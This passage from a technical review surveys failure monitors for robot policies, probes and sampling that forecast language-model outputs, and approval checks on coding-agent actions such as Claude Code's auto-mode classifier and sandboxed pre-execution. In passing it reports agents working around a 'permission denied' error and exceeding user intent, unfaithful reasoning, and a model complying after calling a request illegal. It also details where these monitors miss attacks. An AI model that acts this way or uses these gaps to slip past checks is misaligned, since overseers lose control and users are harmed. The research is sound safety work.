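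FIPER sums each score over a recent window and compares the sum with a threshold. It sets the threshold by conformal prediction or a simpler method, using 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one. The simulated tasks were sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing the T-shaped block. The real ones were folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing the chair. Römer and colleagues changed the objects or their positions to make the policies fail.

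FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78% over the five tasks, compared with 69% for the best of four earlier methods and 68% for STAC. It ranged from 66% on the sorting task to 96% on the chair task. FIPER's correct alarms came on average 30% of the way through the time allowed for the task, compared with 42% for STAC. These alarm times leave out the failures each monitor missed and, like Sentinel's, are not measured relative to the moment of failure.

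With the simpler threshold, which has no guarantee, FIPER's average recall was about 91%, but it also flagged 35% of successful runs. With a conformal threshold that permits false alarms in 1–10% of successful runs, it flagged 16% of them, recall fell to 72%, and the average alarm came later, at 47% of the allowed time. The guarantee covers only successes of the kind used to set the threshold, and many test runs had unfamiliar objects, which probably explains why the false-alarm rate exceeded 10%. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms. With the simpler threshold, a version that raised an alarm on either signal caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

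### Two numbers from each new plan

Drawing many chunks takes time that a large policy may not have. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use only the chunk the policy produces anyway. Their first signal is the disagreement between that chunk and the previous one. If a chunk has $H$ commands of $D$ numbers each and the robot carries out $s$ of them before planning again, the disagreement is

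$$\mathrm{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-s)D} \sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1} \lVert a_{t+i|t-s} - a_{t+i|t} \rVert^2,$$

where $a_{t+i|t-s}$ is the old command for a given moment and $a_{t+i|t}$ the new one. The second signal is the size of the new chunk:

$$\mathrm{ACM}_t = \sqrt{\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \lVert a_{t+i|t} \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose a robot moving along a line plans movements in chunks of four and carries out two before planning again. Its old chunk was 1, 1, 1, 1 centimetres and its new one is 3, 3, 2, 2. The last two movements of the old chunk overlap with the first two of the new one, so the disagreement is $(2^2 + 2^2)/2 = 4$. The chunk's size has grown from 2 to about 5.1. Huang and colleagues observe that normal progress consists of small, smooth movements, and that oversized corrections often come before a failure.

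At each new plan, a small network with a memory takes the two numbers and the time elapsed, and outputs a probability of failure. It also receives the task description at the start. Unlike FIPER, it learns from failed runs as well as successful ones.

Huang and colleagues measured how well scores from the first quarter of a run separate failed runs from successful ones. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that, in a randomly chosen pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run has the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. They tested four VLAs on simulated table-top and kitchen tasks. On tasks absent from the monitor's training, ActProbe averaged 74% and the SAFE-MLP probe, described below, averaged 65%. On tasks included in that training, SAFE-MLP did better than ActProbe in two of five settings.

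The evidence from a real robot is much weaker. Huang and colleagues ran the monitors on recordings of a humanoid attempting to pick up a pear 12 times and a milk carton 12 times. ActProbe classified 11 of the 24 runs correctly, SAFE-MLP five, and a single-chunk version of STAC one. Because every run either succeeds or fails, either always raising an alarm or never raising one would have been right in at least 12. ActProbe was trained on simulated runs and kept its threshold from simulation, which seems not to have carried over to the real robot.

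### Reading the policy's activations

A policy's internal activations may contain information about the scene that the output movements leave out. A probe is a small classifier trained on such activations. The probe in *SAFE* reads the last layer of a VLA, just before the model turns its activations into movements. If $e_\tau$ is the list of activations at step $\tau$, the simpler version, SAFE-MLP, computes

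$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau)),$$

where $g$ is a small trained network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, replaces the sum with a network that has a memory. Both learn from failed and successful runs on many tasks.

In simulation, with three VLAs, SAFE-MLP reached an average AUC of 78% on unseen tasks and SAFE-LSTM reached 77%. The best alternative, which compares new activations with stored ones from earlier runs, reached 74%. Because SAFE-MLP's score can only grow during a run, some of its AUC might again come from failed runs lasting longer. But SAFE-LSTM has no running total and did almost as well, so run length is unlikely to be the main explanation. SAFE-MLP again did best on a real robot arm with 13 tasks.

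These AUC figures use the highest score from the whole run, including any time after the robot has dropped the object. They therefore measure how well SAFE recognises a failed run, but not whether it can detect a failure before it happens.

### When did the run fail?

Lead time depends on which moment counts as the failure. Suppose a robot must put a carrot in the left-hand bowl. After 6 seconds it starts drifting to the right, after 8 it is above the wrong bowl, and after 9 it lets go. An alarm at 7 seconds gives two seconds of warning if the failure is the release, but comes a second late if the failure is the start of the drift.

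For *SAFE*, people watched the failed runs and marked the moment when they thought the failure happened or someone needed to step in. Podolinsky and colleagues had Gemini, a general-purpose AI model, label videos by a similar rule. Gemini marks the earliest moment when the mistake becomes apparent or, if there is no single mistake, the moment when an operator would take over. If the robot behaves sensibly but runs out of time, the failure time is the end of the run, so every alarm in such a run counts as early.

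Huang and colleagues claim that SAFE cannot detect a failure until it happens. The figures in *SAFE* are more favourable. They plot accuracy against average alarm time and mark the failure times that people chose, and *SAFE* concludes that the probe can detect failures early and "potentially before the failure happens". But averages can hide late alarms. If two runs fail at 10 and 30 seconds and the alarms come at 12 and 20, the average alarm is four seconds ahead of the average failure, although the first alarm was late. In the individual real-robot failures shown in *SAFE*, the alarm comes after the robot has frozen or the object has slipped out of the gripper, which supports Huang and colleagues' claim.

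Answering this requires comparing each alarm with the failure in the same run. Podolinsky and colleagues made this comparison on 2,180 simulated runs of one VLA on 218 tasks, 1,000 runs of two VLAs on ten harder household tasks, and 399 runs on a real arm. They count a failure as caught early if the alarm comes at or before the labelled time of failure. Their score is the share of failures caught early, averaged over all false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect monitor would score 100, and one whose alarms were unrelated to failure would score about 20 at most.

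Their version of SAFE-LSTM scored between 63 and 76 on familiar simulated tasks, so it often raises an alarm before the failure, contrary to Huang and colleagues' claim. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, it scored between 30 and 51.

### Training on the moments before a failure

SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including those after the robot has dropped the object. Podolinsky and colleagues suspected that this mostly teaches a probe to recognise runs that have already failed. Their probe, VLA-TuG, is trained only on the part of each failed run up to the failure. It reads a middle layer of the VLA and also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp. On the 218 tasks, it caught fewer failures early when they trained it on other parts of the run.

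Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, object to SAFE's labels for a different reason. A robot may pick up a carrot correctly and fail only when placing it, so labelling the grasp as a failure gives the probe a mislabelled example. Their method requires only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest in a successful one, and that scores within a failed run be higher after their sharpest jump than before it. Its alarms come close to the labelled failure time.

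The two criticisms conflict. VLA-TuG's training treats the good grasp as a warning sign because a failure followed, while Park and colleagues' method learns to keep the score low at that moment. Park and colleagues' method suits a monitor that should stop a robot as soon as something goes wrong. For prediction, Podolinsky and colleagues' labels make more sense, provided that something in the earlier steps distinguishes the runs that will fail.

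The table gives the early-detection scores on tasks that the monitors never trained on.

| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | STAC | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, first VLA | 48 | 35 | 36 | 27 |
| Household tasks, second VLA | 47 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| 218 tasks: new task | 40 | 40 | 28 | 23 |
| 218 tasks: new combination of skill and objects | 47 | 41 | 29 | 14 |
| 218 tasks: new skill | 39 | 30 | 22 | 14 |
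| Real arm: new task | 26 | 25 | not tested | not tested |

Within the 218 tasks, VLA-TuG's advantage over SAFE-LSTM is largest when the skill is new, but its score on new skills is far below the 68 it reached on familiar tasks in the same test. On the real arm, both probes do barely better than guessing, although each of those tests had only 12 to 14 successful runs for setting the threshold.

ActProbe's results conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, in which it beat SAFE on unfamiliar tasks. The two groups used different tasks and measures. Each ran the other methods itself and found its own method best overall, so a test by a third group would be stronger evidence than either.

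VLA-TuG's threshold can come with a guarantee that it meets targets for both false alarms and early recall. In four to seven of 14 tests, depending on the target, the program found no threshold that met both, so it returned none. When it returned one, both targets held every time on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks the false-alarm target held in only 40–86% of cases.

The guarantee also gives a minimum precision, between 58% and 71%, but flagging every run would already give 58%, because 58% of the runs failed. Precision also drops when failures are rarer, as it did at the delivery robot's kerbs. A monitor that flags 35% of failures and 20% of successes has a precision of 71% if 58% of runs fail, but only 16% with a better policy that fails in 10% of runs.

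### What each monitor requires

A company that buys a closed policy may be able to read its commands but not its activations, which rules out SAFE and VLA-TuG. ActProbe needs the least access.

| Monitor | Access to the policy | Extra computing | Failed runs for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | many sampled chunks | high for large policies | none |
| FIPER | sampled chunks and image summary | sampling and a small network | none |
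| ActProbe | the chunk it outputs | about 3 milliseconds | yes |
| SAFE | last-layer activations | under 1 millisecond | yes |
| VLA-TuG | middle-layer activations | about 0.1 milliseconds | yes, with failure times |

Agia and colleagues drew 256 chunks at a time, but from fairly small policies. According to *SAFE*, drawing even ten slowed two large VLAs by factors of 1.5 and 2.2. Failed runs are easier to collect in simulation than on a real robot, where someone has to let the failures happen. Labelling the failure times is cheap, and Podolinsky and colleagues spent less than 50 dollars on all their labels.

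FIPER was tested on policies that each perform a single task, so its results do not show how well it would work with an unfamiliar instruction. A method that learns what success looks like may raise an alarm on every new task. ActProbe, SAFE and VLA-TuG can learn signs of failure that different tasks share, but their early-detection scores still drop when the task changes.

### Failures without an early sign

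Failures are hardest to predict from movements when the robot confidently does the wrong thing. If it reaches smoothly for the wrong mug, its successive plans agree and its movements are of normal size. FIPER doesn't raise an alarm either if the scene is familiar or the plans are not scattered. In Podolinsky and colleagues' 218 tasks, 37% of failures involved the wrong object, compared with under 2% in the household tasks. ActProbe also did worse on the 218 tasks than on the household tasks, whether the tasks were familiar or unfamiliar. This is consistent with wrong-object failures being harder to predict, but doesn't prove it.

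Other failures begin after the policy has issued its commands. An object may slip because it is heavier or smoother than it looks, and neither the chunk nor the activations can contain information that the camera never captured. To get more from the available information, the monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts how the proposed movements will change an internal summary of the scene, then estimates the risk of failure from the predicted summary. This might reveal a poorly aligned grasp before the gripper closes, but it can't reveal grease hidden from the camera.

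A stalled robot can be recognized only by how long the stall lasts, because its plan stays stable while it repeats the same small movement, and successful runs also include a few seconds of hesitation. Sentinel's vision-language model detected these steady failures better than STAC did because it compared the video with the task and the time remaining. But the model took 14 seconds on average to reply, and in the 218 tasks a robot's choice of the wrong object became apparent after about six seconds.

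## Can a language model's next output be known before it is written?

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token and adds it to the text. The exact probability of each possible next token is therefore available before the program draws one. A language-model agent deletes a folder by writing a command, so predicting the text also predicts the action.

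A whole command is much harder to forecast than a single token. If $x$ is the text so far, the probability of the output $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ is a product:

$$\Pr(y_1,\ldots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1}).$$

To find the exact chance that the output breaks a rule, a monitor would have to add up this product over every output that breaks the rule. With 100,000 possible tokens at each position, there are $10^{100}$ possible outputs of just 20 tokens, so monitors have to estimate the chance instead.

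### Writing the next steps several times

A monitor can have the model continue the same text several times, without carrying out any of the results, and count how many continuations break a rule. Alamdari and colleagues use this method for agents. With $m$ continuations of $k$ steps each, the estimated risk is

$$\hat{M}_k(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j,$$

where $b_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't.

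Checking a continuation against a rule takes two programs. A labeller, which can be another language model, records which simple statements, such as "the agent picked up the box", are true at each step. A second program tracks what the rule still requires. If the rule is to pick up the box and later put it down, only putting it down remains once the agent has picked it up.

This division of labour helps because language models are bad at judging long logs on their own. When checking a simple rule that one event must follow another, smaller models became less accurate once the events were about 10 steps apart. The largest models handled the simple rule but not a more complicated one. A small model that only labelled events, combined with the tracking program, found violations more reliably than the largest models judging whole logs.

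Alamdari and colleagues tested the forecasts on agents in three text-based simulations, which involved delivering packages by truck, cooking a meal and mixing paint. At each step the monitor estimated the chance of a violation within the next three steps. If the chance passed a threshold, the monitor intervened in one of three ways:

- It had the model write five alternatives and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
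- It added what the rule still required to the prompt.
- It used the output of a copy of the model that had instructions to follow the rules but not to do the task.

For every combination of model and simulation, at least one of these interventions reduced violations over 40 runs, and the agents did their tasks about as well as before. But the baseline was no intervention, so a reminder at every step, without a forecast, might have worked equally well.

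The continuations were also more random than the agent's real behaviour, because Alamdari and colleagues set the temperature, the number that divides the model's raw scores, to 0.2 for the agent and 0.8 for the monitor's samples. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and the one that begins a safe command scores 1 point higher than the one that begins an unsafe command. At a temperature of 0.2, the difference becomes 5, and the agent starts the unsafe command in 0.7% of cases. At 0.8, the difference is 1.25, and 22% of the samples start it. The higher temperature makes rare violations easier to find, but the share of bad continuations no longer measures how often the agent would break the rule.

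Without this adjustment, rare violations take many samples to find. If the agent breaks a rule in 1% of continuations, ten samples will contain no violation 90% of the time. The monitor needs 299 samples for a 95% chance of catching at least one. Generating a continuation takes as much computation as generating the real output, so ten continuations of three steps each take about 30 times as much computation as the step they are meant to check.

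In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) sampled 10 to 50 answers per question to estimate how reliable an answer was. None of their answers was longer than 36 tokens, whereas an agent may write hundreds of tokens before each action. However, sampling requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works with models that a company rents.

### A forecast from the prompt alone

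Before a model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt, which produces activations at every layer. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes to predict features of the finished output from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

In one example, the prompt is a question about whether osteoclasts, a type of cell, deposit or resorb bone. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes a short explanation and then picks an option. A reader can guess its choice once the explanation mentions "bone reabsorption", but the probe predicts it before the explanation begins.

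To train a probe, Ashok and May let the model write its full output for many prompts. A program then reads a label from each output, such as which option the model chose, whether it refused to answer, or whether it kept to a required format. The probe, a simple linear classifier, learns to predict the label from the model's activations at layer 18 of 32. Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough.

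The probe makes a forecast only when it is confident. Ashok and May look for the lowest confidence threshold above which at least 90% of its forecasts are correct on prompts kept out of training. Suppose 120 forecasts have a confidence of at least 0.7, and 102 of them (85%) are correct. At 0.8, there are 80 forecasts, and 74 of them (92.5%) are correct. If no threshold between these two values reaches 90%, the threshold is 0.8. The probe abstains when its confidence is below the threshold, and the model writes its output as usual. If no threshold reaches 90%, the probe always abstains.

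The 90% is better understood as a target than as the provable guarantee Ashok and May describe. They call their method conformal prediction, but they choose the threshold by measured accuracy, without the allowance for chance that conformal prediction gets from ranking past errors.

They first used the probes to reduce computation. On 27 datasets, the model had to explain its reasoning and then classify a text or choose between two answers. Whenever the probe was confident, the system returned the probe's forecast instead of having the model write out its reasoning and answer. This reduced computation by 65% on average, but only 5% on the worst dataset. Accuracy rose slightly on average and fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. The probe tended to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model got wrong, so some of the wrong forecasts were correct answers to the questions.

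They then tested the probes as early warnings for other behaviour.

| Behaviour | Share of prompts with a forecast | Forecasts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a malicious request | 83% | over 90% |
| Declining an unanswerable question | 15% and 44% on two datasets | over 90% |
| Failing to produce a required data format (JSON) | over 8% on two datasets, none on a third | at least 84% |
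| Giving a low-confidence answer | about 4% | high, but varied |

The result for malicious requests is less impressive than it looks. The test mixed malicious and harmless requests, and the model was told to refuse only the malicious ones. If the model mostly obeyed, a probe could score well just by recognising malicious requests. A safety monitor has to find the malicious requests that the model will answer, and 90% overall accuracy doesn't show how many of those the probe catches.

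For multiple-choice questions and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), Ashok and May also trained probes on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out. Computing fell by 81% on average, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The probes seem to have been confident more often on unfamiliar data, and also wrong more often, although the 81% average covers fewer kinds of task than the 65% figure.

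The probes did little better than guessing at whether the model's answer would be wrong. This makes sense, because the activations can show which answer the model is likely to give, but if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise a mistake, that knowledge is not in the activations either. Forecasts were also slightly worse for longer outputs. Across three sizes of Llama, the larger models were easier to predict, but the largest had 70 billion parameters, and the study did not test the much larger models that companies now use as agents.

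### Reading the unfinished reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they respond. A monitor can use this reasoning as well as the prompt to help predict the response, and if the reasoning is long, there is still time to stop the response.

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested whether a model's reasoning shows if it will comply with a harmful request. They used openly available models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which other developers had trained further on reasoning problems, mainly in maths and science. This training had made the models refuse harmful requests less often. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that the request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, then gave the instructions anyway.

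Chan and colleagues compared a probe on the model's activations with several monitors that read only the text. The table gives F1 scores for one 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmful requests. F1, which combines precision and recall, is high only when both are high.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses at the true rate | 27 | 24 | 33 |
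| ModernBERT, trained on this task | 44 | 32 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Classifier for harmful text | 52 | 52 | 59 |
| Probe | 69 | 71 | 74 |

These scores measure how well the probe identifies refusals, not harmful responses. In the first column, about 27 of every 100 responses are refusals. An F1 of 69 could mean that the probe recognises 19 of the 27 refusals and mistakes 9 of the 73 harmful responses for refusals. Used to warn of harmful responses, it would then catch 88% of them and raise a false alarm on 30% of the refusals. Other combinations give the same F1, so neither percentage can be worked out from the score alone.

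The probe had the best F1 for all five models. But on a measure that averages precision over all thresholds, a text classifier scored 61 to the probe's 54 on one model, and about the same as the probe on another. The advantage of activations over text is therefore less consistent than Chan and colleagues suggest.

Seven computer science students also made predictions for a sample of 60 cases, and they did worse than a probe trained on 100 examples. Students who had studied the same 100 examples did worse than those who hadn't. They said afterwards that they had relied on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning.

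Chan and colleagues tested early forecasts by giving the probe only the first part of the reasoning. With no reasoning, the probe scored about 50, which fits Ashok and May's finding that the prompt alone carries information about the output. The score rose steadily to between 75 and 80 at the end of the reasoning. When the model still had 50 sentences to write, the probe scored 50 to 60 if it had seen 30 to 40 sentences, but only 35 to 40 if it had seen five or fewer. Chan and colleagues conclude that a reliable forecast requires about half of the reasoning.

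Probes trained on complete reasoning did better on unfinished reasoning than probes trained specifically to predict ahead. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's response is often largely settled early. The evidence is only correlational, because they did not test whether changing the activations would change the response. They also tested only one behaviour, refusal, on models that had received no safety training after learning to reason.

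Written reasoning can also leave out what determines the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. A monitor that reads only the text would often miss this influence. A probe might detect it, but it outputs a number without an explanation, so the person who receives the alarm has nothing to check it against.

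### Asking the model what it will do

A monitor could also ask the model. Alamdari and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to sampling, but they used only sampling in their tests.

In early work described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Laine and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were fairly good at predicting their own outputs in hypothetical situations. The same models did barely better than chance at predicting which of two rules they would follow when both fitted a situation equally well. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model did better, which suggests that it had information about itself that the other lacked.

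Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could predict its own output by running the same computation it would use to answer, without examining its internal states. That would be good enough for a monitor, since only the accuracy of the forecast matters. But the ability to make these forecasts came from special training.

Later tests have mostly provided evidence against the idea that models have special knowledge of themselves. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that compared what each of 21 models reported about its language with the probabilities it assigned to sentences. When the two matched, it was because similar models behave alike. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well or better.

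The study most relevant to monitoring is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which measured how often models misbehave in different situations and asked the models to predict these rates. One test, for example, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each school or university subject. The researchers ran nine such tests on nine models, and ran three of the models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning.

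The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
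| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted a model better than that model predicted itself when both had the same record of the model's past rates. The newest models were no better at self-prediction than the smaller ones.

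Models also predicted that they would behave better than they did. Their predictions of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A monitor that relies on asking a model what it will do should therefore ask what a generic agent would do. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

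Self-prediction looks slightly more promising for agents. In two tests of whether agents keep to a policy, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, so there was more for a model to know about itself. A model's predictions about itself had correlations of 0.11 and 0.22, while its predictions about agents in general had −0.09 and 0.02. But other models' predictions about themselves did about as well or better, at 0.24 and 0.21. All these figures are for rates over many cases, and forecasting a single output is even harder.

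### When each tool result changes the context

Most of these experiments test forecasts of a single answer to a fixed prompt. An agent, however, takes an action, receives a result from a tool such as a search engine or a file system, and chooses its next action based on the result. That result doesn't exist yet when the monitor makes its forecast.

Suppose an agent is tidying up a shared drive and is about to list the files in a folder. In nine cases out of ten the command works, and the agent then has a 1% chance of breaking a rule. In the tenth case it receives a "permission denied" message, and there is a 40% chance that it will look for a forbidden way around the restriction. The risk before the command runs is

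$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 4.9\%.$$

Once the command's result arrives, the risk is either 1% or 40%. The activations before the command can't show which, since the model hasn't yet received that result.

Sampling has the same problem. In Alamdari and colleagues' formula, the inputs after the first sampled step are empty, so the model continues writing without any responses from the environment. If it continues as though every command had worked, the monitor would estimate the risk in this example at about 1%. To estimate the risk more accurately, the monitor would also have to predict the tool's responses.

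Testing an agent in invented situations is usually a poor way to predict what it will do in a real one. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write scenarios similar to those in each test and measured how the target model behaved in them. The correlation with its behaviour in the real test averaged only 0.14. It reached 0.56 in one test of agents that act against their instructions or their users' interests, but they found no comparable correlation in the other tests. Sampling continuations from the exact text of the current run avoids the mismatch between invented and real situations, at least for the next action.

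The methods for single answers therefore carry over best to agents if the monitor repeats them after every tool result and predicts only the next action. A probe takes little enough compute to repeat this often, but its errors add up over a long run. If it raises a false alarm on 5% of safe steps, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt 87% of safe 40-step runs. A threshold set on single prompts would have to be much stricter for an agent. It would also need testing on whole runs, because the text an agent has accumulated after 40 tool results may look nothing like the prompts the probe was trained on.

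## How well do checks on a software agent's proposed action work?

A software agent writes its next action as text, such as a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) or a tool call (a request to send a particular email, for instance). A program can hold that text back while a second model judges it, and then run the action, block it or send it to a person. Because the second model already has the exact text, it only has to judge what the action will do and whether the user wanted that, and doesn't have to forecast the action itself.

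The effect of a proposed action can still be hard to judge. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the command `make clean && make`. What this deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. The command deletes only the build folder in one project but the source code and its whole history in another, so a check that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

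### What the classifier in Claude Code receives

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and tended to stop reading them closely. In auto mode, a language model called the classifier decides instead of the user. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

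Auto mode allows many actions without having the classifier check them. It allows read-only tools, and it allows edits to files inside the project because users can normally undo them with version control (software that stores earlier versions). The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

In the March version, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward approval. It also removed the results of the tool calls, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. So if the agent proposed to cancel job "abc123", the classifier couldn't tell whether the agent had found that name in a list or made it up. But in Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it also received the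 explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that the user had plainly asked for.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If that answer is to block, the classifier rereads the same text and reasons before deciding. This second stage can release an action but can't block one that the first stage allowed, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the false alarm rate fell from 8.5% after the first stage to 0.4% after both. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

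After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode hands the decision to the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes has not agreed to it overwriting the project's shared history. A better forecast of the command's effect would not have prevented these errors.

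### Tests by Anthropic and by others

The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were missed actions. The true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases also come from Anthropic's internal sessions, so outsiders can't check them.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" when the list also contains similar jobs that belong to other people. The researchers decided in advance which jobs the agent was allowed to change, and another language model labelled each of the agent's 253 changes as safe or unsafe. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 44.

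Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes later tests, which Anthropic ran or paid for. In one, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a practice environment, and a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. In another, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions.

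| Cases | Who ran the test | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real sessions | Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Artificial data leaks | Anthropic | 5.7% of 1,000 | not reported |
| Commands shown to paid testers | Anthropic | 11% of 1,053 | not reported |
| Artificial attacks, after improvements | Apollo Research for Anthropic | 7% | not reported |
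| Ambiguous requests, all changes | Ji and colleagues | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
| Ambiguous requests, changes the classifier judged | Ji and colleagues | 70% of 91 | 32% of 69 |

The 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues point out, because Ji and colleagues' test puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases come from ordinary work. Part of the 81% comes from file edits inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 changes and which auto mode allows without running the classifier. But the classifier also missed most of the unsafe changes it did check. Auto mode raised the share of requests that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

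The paid testers did far worse than the classifier, blocking the dangerous command in 13.6% of cases, and in only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. This is good evidence that people who approve commands all day stop noticing dangerous ones, but weaker evidence about developers working on their own projects, since the testers had nothing to lose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

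Anthropic also commissioned a test of planted instructions. None of the attacks succeeded against its three newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without it. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the classifier, the test provides almost no evidence of how well the classifier works.

Apollo Research's test supports giving the classifier more information about the project. After a first round of testing, Anthropic added details such as whether the project's files are public. The classifier then caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught, when tested on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier now also receives a list of the changes at risk before a command that could discard unsaved work.

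### Running the command before approving it

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to keep the result. The command runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with no network connection. A program records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A second model receives this record along with the user's request and the conversation so far. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, the program restores the sandbox to its earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

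To test this, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run an ordinary-looking tool that also destroys a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table shows how the same approving model performed when given different information.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
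|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | not applicable |
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in the sandbox | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a record of a tool's effects, the model prevented harm mainly by blocking almost everything suspicious, including most of the dangerous tools' safe twins. When it was given a prediction of the effects, it prevented more harm but raised just as many false alarms. It could tell a dangerous tool from its safe twin only when it was given the observed effects.

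Auto mode's checks blocked few commands of either kind, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so these results don't measure the product as Anthropic supplies it. Replacing auto mode's check with Caper's, while keeping the same model and agent, reduced the harm rate to 6.9%.

Wu and colleagues designed these tasks to hide the damage from anyone reading the command, which favours their method. The difference was smaller on SABER, a set of 682 tasks built by another group, where harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without a check, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Results also depend on the approving model. When a weaker model was given the observed effects, the share of safe twins it blocked fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

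Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to approve a command, about the same as the approving model took without the record. But the method works only for effects that a computer can undo. Restoring the sandbox cannot recall a sent email, so Caper has to cut the network connection before it runs anything.

### From single actions to whole tasks

Some agents operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests whether another model, called a guard, can recognise when such an agent is about to do something unsafe. Each of the 324 test items contains the user's instruction, a screenshot with a text description of its contents, and a proposed action. The guard must label the action as allowed, unrelated to the task but harmless, or unsafe. People assigned the correct labels using the same information as the guard.

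The items came from runs on OSWorld, an existing set of desktop tasks:

- 49 are actions from ordinary runs.
- 217 come from runs that the researchers interrupted after a few steps. A model then invented a different task that could start from the same screen, and proposed how to begin it. For 105 of these items, the researchers asked for a task with a subtle safety risk.
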